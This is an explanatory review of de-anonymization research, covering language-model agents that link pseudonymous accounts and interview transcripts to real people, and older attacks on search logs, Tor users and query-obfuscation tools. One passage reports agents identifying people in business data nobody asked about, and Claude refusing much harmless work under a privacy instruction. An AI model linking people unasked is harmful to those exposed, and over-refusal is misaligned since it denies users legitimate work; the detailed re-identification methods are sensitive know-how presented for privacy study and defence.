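An adaptation of the Netflix score linked one person (0.1%). It described each user by 332 yes-or-no attributes, such as employers, cities and programming languages, and gave rare ones more weight. It ranked the right account first for 5.1% of people, but its confidence measure couldn't separate those matches from the mistakes. A few hundred coarse attributes contain far less information than a film-rating history, so the gap between 0.1% and 45.1% partly reflects using the method on data it doesn't suit.

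### Film fans

Lermen and colleagues therefore ran a test closer to the original. They took 9,781 Reddit users who had posted in 2024 both in the site's main film forum and in at least one of five smaller ones. A model turned each user's posts into lists of films, dates and estimated ratings, one for the main forum and one for the smaller forums. The task was to match each user's two lists.

| Films in both lists | Users | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
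|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,729 | 3.1% | 1.2% |
| 2 to 4 | 3,693 | 8.4% | 2.5% |
| 5 to 9 | 1,118 | 23.2% | 7.1% |
| 10 or more | 241 | 48.1% | 17.0% |
| All | 9,781 | 8.5% | 2.8% |

People who talk about more films are much easier to find, but there are few of them. At 90% precision, more than half of the roughly 830 people linked had fewer than five films in common between their two lists.

These rates are far below the 68% that Narayanan and Shmatikov reached with two films. Their simulated attacker knew roughly how many stars a subscriber gave and on which day. The Reddit lists contain only a model's estimate of how much a user liked a film, and the user may have discussed it in the two forums months apart. The Netflix-style score linked almost nobody at 99% precision from the same lists. That comparison may not be quite even, because in the paper's invented example the model also uses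 the fact that two reviews praise the same actor in the same rooftop scene, which a score based on stars and dates can't do.

Language models can also carry out the original attack. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, gave agents 1,000 records from the Netflix file and a few blurred ratings from one of them, with only general instructions to compare films, stars, dates and overall patterns. With eight known ratings, GPT-5 found the right record 99% of the time, about the same as the hand-built score. With two ratings, it succeeded 79% of the time, against 56% to 60% for the score. Claude 4.5 succeeded 53% of the time, and often failed because it did not choose between several candidates. The hand-built score also returns no match when the top two records are close, which may explain some of GPT-5's lead. The agents searched only 1,000 records, whereas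 the full file has 480,189.

Ko and colleagues also tried to identify people in the AOL search logs. They dropped users who had searched for their own names and picked 40 histories that kept returning to the same places, jobs or unusual interests. An agent with web search proposed identities, and the researchers found public evidence to support ten of them. They had picked promising cases, so the result doesn't give a success rate for the whole file, and nobody checked the matches with the ten people. Still, the logs had been public for almost twenty years, and the attack needed no special software.

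### The same person a year later

In the last fixed-set test, Lermen and colleagues split Reddit users' histories in two, discarded a year of comments around the split and tried to match the halves. The targets were the earlier halves of 5,000 users' histories. The candidates were the later halves from those users and 5,000 later halves from other users.

| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
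|---|---|---|
| Netflix-style score on shared forums | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Embedding search | 38.3% | 16.0% |
| Search, then a model's choice | 47.8% | 20.3% |
| Search, choice and tournament | 67.3% | 38.4% |

The tournament made the second-largest difference, after the embeddings. It didn't help with the film fans, where it identified 0.7% of people at 99% precision, compared with about 3% using simple confidence scores. In that test, the tournament used a smaller model than the one that had already checked the matches.

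Everyone in this test had written at least 200 comments over three years or more, so we can infer little from the results about people who post only occasionally. The older method is again a weak baseline, because its only input was which forums each person used. Stylometry would have been a stronger one. LUAR, a network trained to recognise authors from Reddit comments, was an obvious candidate, but the researchers left combining style and content for later work.

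### Larger crowds and missing owners

Every target in these tests had a match among at most 89,000 candidates. To see what happens in larger crowds, Lermen and colleagues varied the number of Hacker News accounts and measured recall at 90% precision. With 1,000 accounts the full method linked 68.3% of people, and with 89,000 it linked 55.2%. Embeddings alone fell from 47.6% to 26.6%. A straight line fits the full method's results fairly well:

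recall (%) = 98.35 − 8.88 × log₁₀(number of candidates)

Each tenfold increase in the crowd lowers the rate by about nine percentage points. Extending the line gives 45% for a million accounts and 27% for 100 million. The first figure is a modest extrapolation from the data, but the second assumes that the line stays straight up to a crowd more than a thousand times larger than any the researchers tested.

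Targets with no match among the candidates are harder to account for. Using the Reddit histories, Lermen and colleagues estimated that a version of the attack without the tournament would still find at least 9% of the users who have a match, at 90% precision, even if only one target in 10,000 had one. They call the trend behind this estimate surprising, and it rests on very little data.

With π = 0.0001 and T = 0.09 in the precision formula given earlier, precision can reach 90% only if F, the share of ownerless records to which the attacker attaches a name, is about one in a million or lower. The researchers ran the attack on 5,000 users without a match, so the lowest nonzero rate they could observe was one in 5,000. The 9% must therefore be the recall at a threshold at which the attack named nobody for any of the 5,000.

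Zero errors in 5,000 attempts is consistent with a true error rate as high as three in 5,000, by the usual 95% bound. At that error rate, precision would be about 1.5% if one in 10,000 targets had a match. The same data can support 90% precision only if at least about 6% of targets have a match. Testing the one-in-10,000 case properly would take millions of users without a match.

### Were the targets too easy?

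The Hacker News users had publicly linked their accounts to their names. When Lermen and colleagues summarised their work on the forum LessWrong, a reader pointed out that none of the people in the matching tests were trying to hide. The researchers agree that this limits their recall results, but they expect their false positive rate to carry over to harder targets.

The paper's own web-search tests offer little support for a stable error rate. The agent gave a wrong name for 7% of the Hacker News users, 3% of the résumé posters and 20% of the academics. The last two groups are tiny, though, so chance could explain much of the difference. An attacker also needs known identities to calibrate the threshold, and the people whose identities he can check are mostly those who are easy to identify.

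The Reddit histories avoid this bias because the researchers didn't need anyone to have linked their accounts. But they have another bias, because the two halves of each account come from one person using one name on one site. Someone who opens a second account to talk about her divorce will probably write differently there.

### Interviews without names

A real case avoids both problems. On 4 December 2025, Anthropic published 1,250 interviews, 125 of them with scientists, in which an AI interviewer had asked professionals how they used AI at work. Anthropic had removed some identifying details.

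Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, found interviews in which 24 scientists discussed published work, then used a model with web search to look for that work. The model reported very high confidence in seven cases, and Li accepted six of them after comparing the transcripts with the publications by hand. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents. Some of the works were dissertations, which identify the interviewee because they have a single author. A paper with five authors only narrows the search to five people, although the interviewee's role in the project may reveal which one it was.

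Ko and colleagues also identified six people, but can't tell whether they were the same six. Lermen and colleagues tried to identify 33 scientists. Their agent named 11, but two of the transcripts contradicted the named person's public record, leaving nine identifications.

In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li tried to identify the people in all 1,250 interviews. A first pass named someone with high confidence for 61 of them. The researchers repeated the search up to four times for each of these and kept a match only if the same name came up in at least three runs, with high confidence in at least two. Together with a less direct version of the search, this gave 43 matches, or 3.4% of the interviews. The match rate was higher among scientists than in the other groups.

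"Verified" here means that the answer was consistent. A model that makes the same mistake every time would pass, and nobody outside Anthropic has a list of names to check the answers against. However, the direct search used a small model, GPT-5.4-mini, and a stronger one would probably have found more people.

An interview reveals more than a search log because the interviewer asks for details. In an example from Ko and colleagues, the search "knee pain" reveals almost nothing about a person, but an assistant that asks how the injury happened may learn when, where and in which sport. They also ran a small test on ChatGPT conversations from their own research group, with names and addresses masked. An agent identified one person from 30 conversations, and the researchers could confirm that it was right.

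Some of the scientists had admitted doubts about their own skills, criticised colleagues or described uses of AI that their employers or journals might not allow. Li wrote to Anthropic a day after the release and suggested withdrawing the data and asking participants for consent again. Anthropic answered that the participants had agreed to have their raw transcripts published and had been free to leave out identifying information. It described the redaction as "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". It then clarified the dataset's description and had done nothing more by 8 January 2026. Li notes that the interviewer had told the general workforce group that their answers wouldn't be "personally attributed" to them.

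### AgentDoxx

Wen and Li built 822 artificial interviews about real people so that they could measure success against known answers. They collected facts from web pages linked by Reddit users who had introduced themselves publicly and invited questions. A language model then used each person's facts to write an interview about AI at work that hinted at employers and publications without naming them. Human judges shown a mixture of these and real Anthropic interviews classified 49.3% correctly, no better than chance.

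Wen and Li tested 15 set-ups, each a model with particular reasoning and search settings. The best five identified between 47.0% and 48.3% of the interviewees. Two of the five used open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Extra searching helped little among these five, which scored about the same even though the slowest took six times as long as the fastest.

Web search matters, but three open-weight models still named 15% to 28% of the people without it, using what they had learned in training. For Kimi K3, training and search were about equally important. In 22.4% of all interviews, it searched for the right name before any result had shown it, and in 19.1% it first found the name in the results. When Wen and Li reran both groups without search, Kimi K3 still named 81% of the people in the first group correctly, but only 25% in the second.

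The agents' main difficulty was finding the right page. Once the person's name had appeared in a search result, the agents identified them 91% of the time, but even the best set-up brought up the name in only 53% of interviews. Hiding from search results would therefore protect many people, but not those the model can identify without searching. In a study by Desai and colleagues, a model with no web access named the people who wrote unpublished peer reviews.

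Most people's risk probably lies closer to the 3.4% from the real interviews than to the 48%. More than half of the 822 people were journalists, filmmakers, company heads, professors or actors, and all had a public presence by design. Results also varied widely by occupation, with confident guesses identifying 51% of the professors and 6% of the actors, averaged over the set-ups. Actors were harder to identify because they share each film credit with a whole cast, while a professor's papers and employer point to one person.

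### Masked names and false details

Wen and Li then altered 143 of the interviews to see what would stop the attack. They chose interviews that at least one set-up had solved, so the starting accuracy is much higher than 48%. The table shows the average of 12 set-ups and the result for Kimi K3, one of the strongest.

| Defence | Average accuracy | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.1% | 97.2% |
| Masking names | 62.0% | 85.3% |
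| Masking names and paraphrasing | 45.9% | 65.0% |
| Deleting the passages that attackers are likely to rely on | 35.1% | 54.5% |
| Replacing true details with false ones | 34.2% | 56.6% |
| Instructing the attacking model to protect privacy | 21.6% | 7.0% |

The masking software searches for names of people, places and organisations. Most direct identifiers had already been removed from the interviews, and a job, a project and a span of years can identify someone even without names.

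False details worked better, although they changed less than 1% of the text, and they prevented every set-up from identifying the interviewee in 44 of the 143 interviews. But some models treated the contradictions as transcription errors and still named the right person. False details would also spoil the interviews for research. Li and Li (2026) found in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* that a rewriting tool that checks its drafts against a simulated attacker may keep more of the content.

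The privacy instruction has the lowest average, but it protects people only from attackers who leave it in place, and anyone running an open-weight model can omit it. Its effect also varied by model. With the instruction, Gemini 3.1 Pro named nobody correctly, while Llama 4 Maverick got slightly more interviews right than without it. In 37% of the cases where a model withheld the name, the name had already appeared in the search results and was therefore in the agent's logs.

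A provider might still want such an instruction, because agents sometimes link people when nobody has asked them to. Ko and colleagues gave agents two small tables with one person in common and an ordinary business question, such as whether customers who write reviews spend more. Claude 4.5 identified the shared person in 70% to 80% of cases, and GPT-5 in up to 25%. The questions required both tables, so answering them almost required some matching. A privacy instruction cut Claude's rate to 7% and slightly lowered the quality of its work. When the user openly asked about a particular person, the same instruction cut Claude's score on the task from 0.99 to 0.45, which suggests that Claude also refused a good deal of harmless work.

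### What an investigation costs

Most people were not worth a detective's time, and that protected their anonymity more than any technical measure did. At the prices in the Hacker News test, an attacker could run 100,000 accounts through an agent for $100,000 to $400,000. If they were all as easy to identify as the test accounts, the attacker would get about 67,000 right names and 7,400 wrong ones. A scammer could tolerate those errors, but a police force acting on the list would investigate thousands of the wrong people, and checking each name first would bring back much of the cost of investigating by hand.

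Paleka and colleagues compared the cost of an AI agent with that of professional investigators. Their agent starts with a known person rather than an anonymous account, and collects public information about them from the web. The agent and the professionals answered the same intrusive questions about consenting volunteers' family, relationships and location, and the agent matched the professionals at one eighteenth of the cost. 爱范儿's *AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, gives the costs as $16 for the agent and nearly $300 for the professionals.

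The agent also wrote full dossiers on about 140 people, at around $100 each, and 89 of them read theirs to the end. They rated the accuracy at 8.2 out of 10 on average. Their median estimate was that a dossier would take a person 30 hours to produce, though most of them had presumably never done such work. One volunteer learned that the agent had worked out his home address from his family's e-mail domain, which combined an abbreviation of the street with the house number. Another found that it had exposed an affair by comparing two relationships. 爱范儿 reports that 27% thought something in their dossier could seriously harm them or someone close to them.

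Lermen and colleagues think that websites can do the most in the short term, by limiting how fast outsiders can download users' posts and by blocking bulk copying. They expect less from the companies that run the models, because summarising a profile, searching and ranking candidates all look like ordinary work, and because nobody monitors a model that an attacker runs on their own computer. Download limits don't protect posts that others have already copied, and they don't protect users from the site itself, which holds every post along with the account that posted it.

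## Can a provider recognise a user who hides behind a proxy?

When a user starts sending her searches through Tor or a proxy, the search engine still has her old queries. It can also read the new ones, because it has to read a query to answer it. To recognise her, it has to match the anonymous queries to the history under her name.

Chatbot users can now hide behind a proxy too. According to Pham and colleagues, numerous start-ups sell credits anonymously and pass on their customers' prompts without the customers' network addresses. A chatbot company might want to identify these users for advertising, and a court might also want them identified. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said that a lawsuit could require the company to produce users' most sensitive conversations.

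Many people behind a proxy identify themselves by signing in, so the provider can recognise them without any attack. *On the effectiveness of Anonymizing Networks for Web Search Privacy* (Peddinti and Saxena, 2011) cites research that counted an average of 1,893 Google users a week at one Tor exit node, the last relay before the open internet. About 872 of them had signed in to Google. When users stay signed out and block cookies, Google has little except the words of their queries to identify them by.

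### How SimAttack scores a query

The attack in *SimAttack* has no training stage. Petit (2016), the study's lead author, sets out the scoring in seven lines. The attacker first strips each query of short function words, pronouns, numbers and dates, and cuts the other words down to their stems, so that "brace" and "braces" match. He then compares the new query with every past query of one candidate, using Dice's coefficient:

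Dice's coefficient = 2 × (words in common) / (words in the new query + words in the past query)

This is 0 when the two queries share no word and 1 when they contain the same words. He sorts the coefficients from lowest to highest, takes the lowest as his starting score, and works through the rest, updating the score each time:

score = α × next coefficient + (1 − α) × score so far

The smoothing factor α is between 0 and 1. He does this for every candidate and names the one with the highest score, or nobody if every score is 0.

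Suppose the new query is "marathon knee brace", α is 0.5 and there are two candidates.

| Candidate | Past query | Shared word | Dice's coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | sourdough starter | none | 0 |
| Ana | knee pain running | knee | 2 × 1 / (3 + 3) = 0.33 |
| Ana | marathon plan boston | marathon | 2 × 1 / (3 + 3) = 0.33 |
| Ben | boston weather | none | 0 |
| Ben | chess openings | none | 0 |
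| Ben | brace door | brace | 2 × 1 / (3 + 2) = 0.40 |

Ana's sorted coefficients are 0, 0.33 and 0.33, so her score goes from 0 to 0.17 to 0.25. Ben's are 0, 0 and 0.40, so his score stays at 0 and then rises to 0.20. The attacker names Ana because her final score is higher.

Ben has the closest single query, because "brace door" is so short that one shared word counts for more. Ana scores higher overall because two of her past queries match. With α at 0.5, the best match supplies half of the weight, the second best a quarter and the third an eighth. The ten best matches carry 99.9% of the weight, so thousands of unrelated searches barely lower a candidate's score. With α above 0.8, the best match would dominate, so the attacker would name Ben. On real searches from 100 users, the choice of α made little difference, and the F1 score stayed between 36.9% and 39.6%.

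Dice's coefficient is cruder than the measure used on the Netflix ratings, which gave rare films more weight. It counts the shared word "free" as much as the shared word "fibromyalgia", although the second is far more useful for identifying the searcher.

### Results on the AOL logs

Petit's team tested the attack on AOL users who had searched on at least 45 different days. The 100 users in the smallest test came from the 1,000 heaviest searchers, and each had made at least 500 searches in three months. The attacker had two thirds of each person's searches as history and had to match the rest to users one at a time. Petit's team doesn't state whether the held-out searches were each person's most recent, and a random split would have inflated the attack's measured success.

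Among 100 users, the attack linked 36.7% of the queries to the right person, with a precision of 42.9%. Among 15,000 users, it linked 11.9%, with a precision of 17.7%. The share of queries linked correctly fell by only about two-thirds, although the group was 150 times larger. Part of that drop occurred because the larger group included people who searched less and so left shorter histories. A random guess among 15,000 people would be right about 0.007% of the time.

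Among 100 users, 74.8% of the queries that the attack missed contained no word from the sender's own history. The sender scores 0 on such a query, so the attack can never pick her. These make up about 47% of all queries, so the attack could link at most about 53%. When it was allowed to name ten suspects per query, recall rose to 52.8%, almost exactly that limit. So if a query shared even one word with the sender's past searches, she was nearly always among the ten best matches, and she ranked first about 70% of the time.

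The unreachable queries also explain the poor precision. The attack names a user whenever any candidate scores above 0, and a query that shares no word with the sender's history often shares one with another user's. A confidence threshold would have raised precision and lowered recall, but the team didn't test one against hidden senders.

In one experiment, the attacker had profiles of 100 relay users and 900 people who weren't using the relay. Adding the 900 extra profiles lowered recall by 11.3 points but raised precision by 32, because many of the stray queries now matched one of the extra people instead of one of the 100. An attacker who knows roughly who uses the relay can add such decoys and treat a match with a decoy as no match.

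Deleting part of a search history only partly protects a user. The attack still linked about 28% of queries when it had a fifth of each person's history, and 16.9% when it had a twentieth. These people searched heavily, so a twentieth was still about 17 searches or more.

### Classifiers against Tor

Five years before SimAttack, Peddinti and Saxena tried the same task with trained classifiers. They treated 60 AOL users as suspects who had moved to Tor. For each suspect, they trained a support vector machine, which looks for the boundary that best separates one person's queries from everyone else's. Its features were each query's words and length. They trained it on the first two months of the logs, and it then had to find the suspect's queries from the third month in a pool with those of 99 to 999 other people.

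The search engine first has to work out who might be using Tor, which it could do by looking for regular users who suddenly stop searching for a week or so. Peddinti and Saxena (2014), in *Web search query privacy*, add that a determined company could run Tor relays and record the addresses that connect to them.

On average the classifiers found 25.95% of a suspect's queries among 100 users and 18.95% among 1,000. For a few suspects they found 80 to 98%, even among 1,000.

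These averages depend heavily on how the researchers chose the 60 users. They picked 20 by search volume, 20 by query length and 20 by the share of queries on sensitive subjects such as illness, weapons and pornography. The subgroup figures give averages of roughly 8%, 27% and 42% respectively among 100 users. The 8% is probably closest to an ordinary person's risk. Fourteen of the 20 people in that group had made fewer than 100 searches in three months, as had 98.7% of all AOL users, and the classifiers found only about one in 23 of their queries.

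The sensitive searchers are the more worrying group, because they have the most reason to use Tor. One of them made 1,467 searches in the test month, and the classifier found 1,416 of them in a pool of 1,000 users. But results for a single user can change abruptly as the pool grows. For another user, the classifier found all 107 queries in pools of up to 500 people and none in a pool of 1,000, probably because somebody with a similar vocabulary had joined. Peddinti and Saxena saw the same effect with the query "j c penney catalog", which the classifier gave to the right user among 100 people but not among 300, because others in the larger pool had used the same words more often.

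Few of the matches were exact repeats of earlier searches. In a check of two users, under 6% of their test queries had appeared word for word in their search history, yet the classifier identified more than 58% of one user's queries and more than 90% of the other's. It could combine words from different searches, so a history containing "famous bike tours" and "New York to California" would let it link "California bike tours" to the same user.

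A pool of 1,000 people is probably much too small. The researchers later estimated that about 750,000 people used Tor for searches without giving themselves away. All of their queries would be in the stream even if, as the researchers argue, a company may care about only a few suspects. Among 1,000 users, the classifier found 45 of the 192 queries sent by AOL user 67910 and wrongly attributed to this person 16 of the 46,062 sent by others, a precision of 74%. (Both papers describe these counts as coming from a pool of 100 users, but they match the results for 1,000.) With 750 times as many strangers and the same error rate, the classifier would return about 12,000 wrong queries with the 45 right ones, and precision would be under 0.5%.

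However, both attacks classified each query separately, and a real search engine wouldn't have to. Peddinti and Saxena point out that Tor keeps a user on the same exit node for a while. If the engine links one query to her, a related query from the same node a few minutes later is probably hers too.

The age of the logs is a smaller problem than whose searches they contain. AOL's customers in 2006 didn't know that anyone would study their searches, whereas Tor users have chosen to hide and may search more cautiously. The researchers answer that people who trust a privacy tool may search as freely as anyone else.

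When Petit's team rebuilt this classifier and ran it on their own 200 heavy searchers, it linked 34.4% of queries, against 36.8% for SimAttack. The main difference was speed. For 1,000 users on a desktop computer, the classifier took five days, including training, and SimAttack took 27 minutes.

### Swapping queries with other people

Some privacy tools let users act as proxies for each other. In a protocol called Useless User Profile, a small group shuffles its queries and each member submits somebody else's, so the search engine links real users to the wrong searches.

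Khan (2020) attacked this protocol with QuPiD, described in *On the Effectiveness of Private Information Retrieval Protocols*. An online service scored each query on ten broad topics, such as health, sports and business, and a classifier compared those scores with each user's past searches. It linked more than 40% of queries to the right person, with a precision of over 70%. The journal version, *QuPiD attack*, by Khan, Ahmad and colleagues, stresses the danger to people who search about their health.

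These figures look better than SimAttack's, but the test was probably easier. Khan tested groups of 3 to 20 users, and a random guess is right a third of the time with 3 users and 5% of the time with 20.

Topic scores could in principle link some queries to their users that SimAttack can't. "Patella support" shares no word with Ana's history, but it would probably score high on health, as "knee pain running" would. But scores on ten topics can't distinguish Ana from another runner with a bad knee. Khan attributed the misses partly to queries with no trace in the user's profile and partly to queries that fitted several profiles.

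Khan also built a tool that compares each query with the user's profile before sending it, and warns her if the two are too alike. On its strictest setting, the profile the search engine could build was about 96% different from her usual one, but she has to avoid her usual searches.

### Chatbot prompts

People tell a chatbot far more than they type into a search box, so hiding the sender may protect them less than it does in search. Pham and colleagues tested this with the PromptAnonBench benchmark. They assumed that the proxy is honest and that the chatbot company serves every request normally while trying to work out who sent it.

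| | WildChat | SWE-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| What people were doing | General conversations with OpenAI models, 2024–25 | Programming with AI agents, mostly Claude Code, 2026 |
| Users | 25,357 | 146 |
| Conversations | 172,509 | 3,989 |
| How the researchers told users apart | Scrambled network address plus browser and language settings | GitHub username or project |

The WildChat identities are approximate. One person with two devices counts as two users, which the researchers note can only make the attack look weaker. But two colleagues on the same office network with the same browser and language would count as one person.

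The test is open-world, so some of the relay's users have no history at the company. Pham and colleagues count both re-identified users and false acceptances by person, so a known user counts as re-identified if the attacker correctly links at least one of her conversations. This differs greatly from SimAttack's count. An attacker who links 11.9% of a person's queries has a 72% chance of linking at least one of ten, assuming that the chances are independent.

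At a false acceptance rate of 10%, attacks using embeddings re-identified 50 to 75% of the known programmers when the history ran up to the switch, compared with at most 5% for random guessing. In WildChat, the best attacks re-identified about 10% of known users, compared with at most 1% for guessing.

The programming result comes from only about 30 known users, so the 50 to 75% means roughly 15 to 23 people. A result of 15 out of 30 is consistent with a true rate anywhere between a third and two thirds. The whole dataset had only 146 users, so a 10% false acceptance rate means at most a dozen strangers were wrongly accepted. The WildChat figure is much more reliable, because those tests had between about 500 and 1,500 known users.

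How useful these links are to a company depends on how many of the relay's users it already knows. Suppose 1,000 people use the relay and the company has a history for half of them. At the WildChat rates, it would correctly link 50 known users and wrongly link 50 strangers. At the programmers' rates, it would correctly link 250 to 375 known users and wrongly link 50 strangers. Both calculations overstate the attack's accuracy, because the measure ignores wrong links for known users. A user with one correct link and three wrong ones still counts as a success.

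Programmers are probably easier to link because they return to the same project for weeks. The researchers removed project names and file paths, but the subject matter remained. A programmer who switched to the relay when she started a new job would be harder to recognise. Open-source developers in Watson's tests were also harder to recognise when the classifier had seen only their work on other projects.

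Letting the attacker name several suspects per conversation hardly helped with the programmers, because the attacker's confident first guesses were mostly right already. It helped more in WildChat. Longer conversations were easier to link in both datasets. Having a language model choose among the best matches worked well for Lermen and colleagues on forum accounts, but in early trials here it did no better than the embeddings alone.

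The attack weakens as the history ages, so a user can gain some protection by waiting. But in one case it still linked two WildChat conversations five months apart, with more than 40,000 conversations to choose from.

### Grouping conversations without a name

The company can also learn something about people for whom it has no history by grouping anonymous conversations that seem to come from the same person. The simplest method that Pham and colleagues tried links any two conversations whose embeddings are close enough, and treats all conversations connected by these links as one author's.

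The researchers score the groups by calculating precision and recall for each conversation. Precision is the share of the conversation's group that has the same author, and recall is the share of that author's conversations that the group contains. If the attacker groups three of Jill's four conversations with one of Mary's, precision and recall are both 75% for each of Jill's three. The researchers average each measure over all conversations and combine the averages into an F score. The best methods scored 0.45 to 0.6 for programmers and 0.4 to 0.5 for WildChat, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for naive baselines such as random groups.

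Those groups contain many errors, but they partly undo the anonymity the relay provides. AOL's file was dangerous because one number linked all of a customer's searches, and a group similarly links a user's conversations. In one of the AOL histories that Ko and colleagues traced to a named person, no single search identified the user, but only one person fitted the profession, local institutions and venues that kept coming up. Neither study combined the two methods by grouping a relay's conversations first and then giving each group to an agent with web search.

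### Rewriting the prompts

A relay could alter the text before passing it on. Pham and colleagues tried four ways to do this and had a language model rate how much of the original meaning survived, from 1 (unusable) to 5 (fully faithful).

| Defence | What it does to a prompt | Meaning kept (programmers) | Meaning kept (WildChat) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAnonymity's scrubber | Replaces names, places and projects with placeholders, and removes catchphrases and odd punctuation | 4.8 | 4.8 |
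| StyleRemix | Rewrites everything in a formal style and the active voice | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| DP-MLM | Replaces each word at random with one that a language model suggests | 1.6 | not tested |
| PromptEmbad | Adds a message claiming that the conversation is about something else | 5.0 | 5.0 |

None of these obfuscation methods made much difference to how many users the attacker re-identified. The first two change names and style but not the user's task, such as debugging a payment system, and the embedding mostly reflects the task.

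This way of counting also makes defences look weak, though the user's real position is similar, because a user stays hidden only if the defence works every time. Suppose a defence halves the attacker's chance of linking any one conversation, from 20% to 10%. Over ten conversations, the attacker's chance of linking at least one falls only from 89% to 65%.

DP-MLM did worst. It has a formal privacy guarantee, but the study used an epsilon of 100 per word, far above the usually accepted value of about 1, so the guarantee offered almost no protection. Even at that setting, DP-MLM made the text unintelligible, and the attacker still re-identified 40 to 50% of the programmers.

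PromptEmbad, which the researchers designed, targets the embedding model. A search program tries many versions of the extra message and keeps the one that moves the conversation's embedding furthest. For example, a conversation about tax might end with a message stating that the subject is beekeeping. PromptEmbad disrupted the grouping of conversations more than any other defence, especially when the defender could test messages on the same embedding model as the attacker. But it barely changed how many users the attacker re-identified.

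Its perfect score for meaning is also misleading, because the researchers told the judge to ignore added messages. Nobody checked whether those messages would make the chatbot talk about bees. The researchers accept that an attacker who knows about the trick can look for the extra message. The attacker could then delete it.

The alternative is to hide the prompt itself. Some systems run the model on encrypted text, and Apple, Google and Meta have built services on sealed hardware meant to keep even the operator from reading prompts. According to Pham and colleagues, these methods either need too much computing for everyday use or work only with certain models, whereas a relay works with almost any chatbot.

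## Do fake queries hide the real ones?

When a tool sends fake queries, the search engine knows who the user is but has to work out which queries she typed herself. A relay instead hides the sender and leaves the query readable.

### How the tools make noise

The best-known of these tools is TrackMeNot, a browser extension that came out in 2006, after the AOL release. By 2010 users had downloaded it 390,909 times, according to Peddinti and Saxena, in *On the Privacy of Web Search Based on Query Obfuscation*. They read its source code and found that it works in a loop:

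1. It starts with a list of queries made from the headlines in a few news feeds.
2. It picks one at random and sometimes changes it, for example by cutting it down to its longest word. It sends the query with the same browser details that accompany the user's own searches.
3. It sometimes clicks on a result, avoiding advertisements.
4. It takes a new word from the results page and puts it in the list in place of an old query.

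The software also reads the results of the user's own searches, so the fake queries should slowly move towards her interests. She sets the rate, from one fake query an hour to ten a minute. She can also turn on a burst mode, which sends several fakes at once whenever she searches.

The first version of TrackMeNot took the words in its fake queries from a fixed list, so a search engine could tell that a query containing any other word was real. *TrackMeNot* (Toubiana, Subramanian and Nissenbaum, 2011) describes a redesign that imitates the timing of the user's searches and sorts news feeds into topics. If the fakes cover only topics the user already searches for, such as health and travel, the search engine can still identify those interests, but it shouldn't be able to tell which queries on those topics are real. If the fakes cover other topics too, they also hide the user's interests, but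 the software has to send many more of them.

Toubiana and colleagues promised users "reasonable doubt" instead of anonymity. They argued that even people who have never installed TrackMeNot benefit, because a search engine that can't detect the software can't rule out that any given query is fake. But the doubt covers only queries that the software might have sent. A headline could easily produce "senate budget vote", but probably not "numb fingers". Fake queries can also cause trouble by including words like "HIV" or "bombings", a problem that the security writer Bruce Schneier raised soon after the release.

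GooPIR puts the fakes and the real query into a single search, joined by OR. For each word in the real query, it picks other words that people use about as often, and it makes each fake as long as the real query. With the default of three fakes, "knee brace" might be sent as "violin harbour OR lemon senate OR knee brace OR carpet turbine". GooPIR then shows the user only the results whose title or description contains a word from the real query.

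GooPIR's designers claim that a search engine can guess the real query only with probability 1/k, where k is the total number of queries joined together, so one in four here. *SimAttack* points out that this assumes the engine knows nothing about the user. If Ana has spent two months searching for running injuries, the engine won't guess that "lemon senate" is her real query.

Plausibly deniable search, which Mummoorthy Murugesan and Chris Clifton proposed in 2009, tries to deal with that problem by using fakes that resemble the user's earlier queries but are about different topics, so each should look like something a real person wanted to know. In a scheme of this kind that Toubiana and colleagues describe, the software also replaces the real query with another that should return the same results. They note that misspelled queries are hard to hide this way, because the software has to correct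 the spelling first.

When the engine receives four queries joined by OR, it can infer that exactly one is real, and the odd format reveals that the user has the tool. Queries sent separately could in principle all be real or all be fake, but the engine can test each one on its own.

### Training a classifier to spot the noise

In 2010 Peddinti and Saxena tested TrackMeNot with ordinary machine-learning software. They picked 60 AOL users with a wide range of habits and set up a separate computer for each, running Firefox and TrackMeNot. A program sent each user's searches from the third month of the logs to Google while TrackMeNot sent its fake ones. After a month, the researchers had 60 mixed logs and knew which queries were real.

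The attacker trained on each user's searches from the first two months, plus 42,334 fake queries that the researchers had collected by running a copy of TrackMeNot for a week. Any search engine could produce such a sample by installing the extension. The features were the words in each query. Adding the time of each query worsened the results, and for one user it cut the share of real queries that logistic regression found from 85% to 11%.

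On average, the best classifiers found 48.88% of the real queries and mistook 0.02% of the fake ones for real. The share of real queries they found ranged from 100% for two users to under 10% for others.

The 48.88% average may be a few points too high. The published averages for each group of users give that figure only if ten people had more than 99.9% of their queries found, but the paper reports that only six of the 60 exceeded 80%. Two columns in the results for those ten people appear to be swapped. Reversing the swap gives an average of about 44%.

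The average error rate of 0.02% also greatly understates how well fake queries protect people who search rarely. Suppose someone makes 20 real searches in a month while TrackMeNot sends one fake a minute for eight hours a day, or 14,880 in all. At the average rates, the attacker would find about ten real queries and wrongly accept three fakes. But for people who had searched between 11 and 100 times in three months, the classifiers found about 33% of the real queries and accepted 0.25% of the fakes as real. The attacker would then have seven real queries and 37 fakes, so only 16% of what it kept would be real.

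The attacker needs the right person's history. When Peddinti and Saxena trained classifiers on one user's searches and tested them on three other users' searches, the classifiers found none of the real queries. Grouping the queries without training also failed because standard methods put the real and fake queries in the same group, though Peddinti and Saxena hadn't tuned those methods. *SimAttack* cites a 2012 attack by Al-Rfou, Jannen and Patwardhan that did pick out TrackMeNot's queries by grouping those sent within short periods.

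Toubiana and colleagues replied that the classifiers missed half of the real queries and that the test was unfair to TrackMeNot. All 60 copies used the default news feeds, and nobody restarted the browsers, so the software never refreshed its list from the feeds. Peddinti and Saxena had defended these choices as realistic, because many users never change default settings and leave their browsers open for weeks. Toubiana and colleagues had added more feeds since the test and expected the attack to do worse against the new version.

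### What SimAttack found

The later test in *SimAttack* used the same 100 heavy AOL searchers and search histories as the hidden-sender experiments. The researchers collected headlines from TrackMeNot's four default feeds for about six weeks in 2014, turned them into fake queries and gave each user 14,880 of them.

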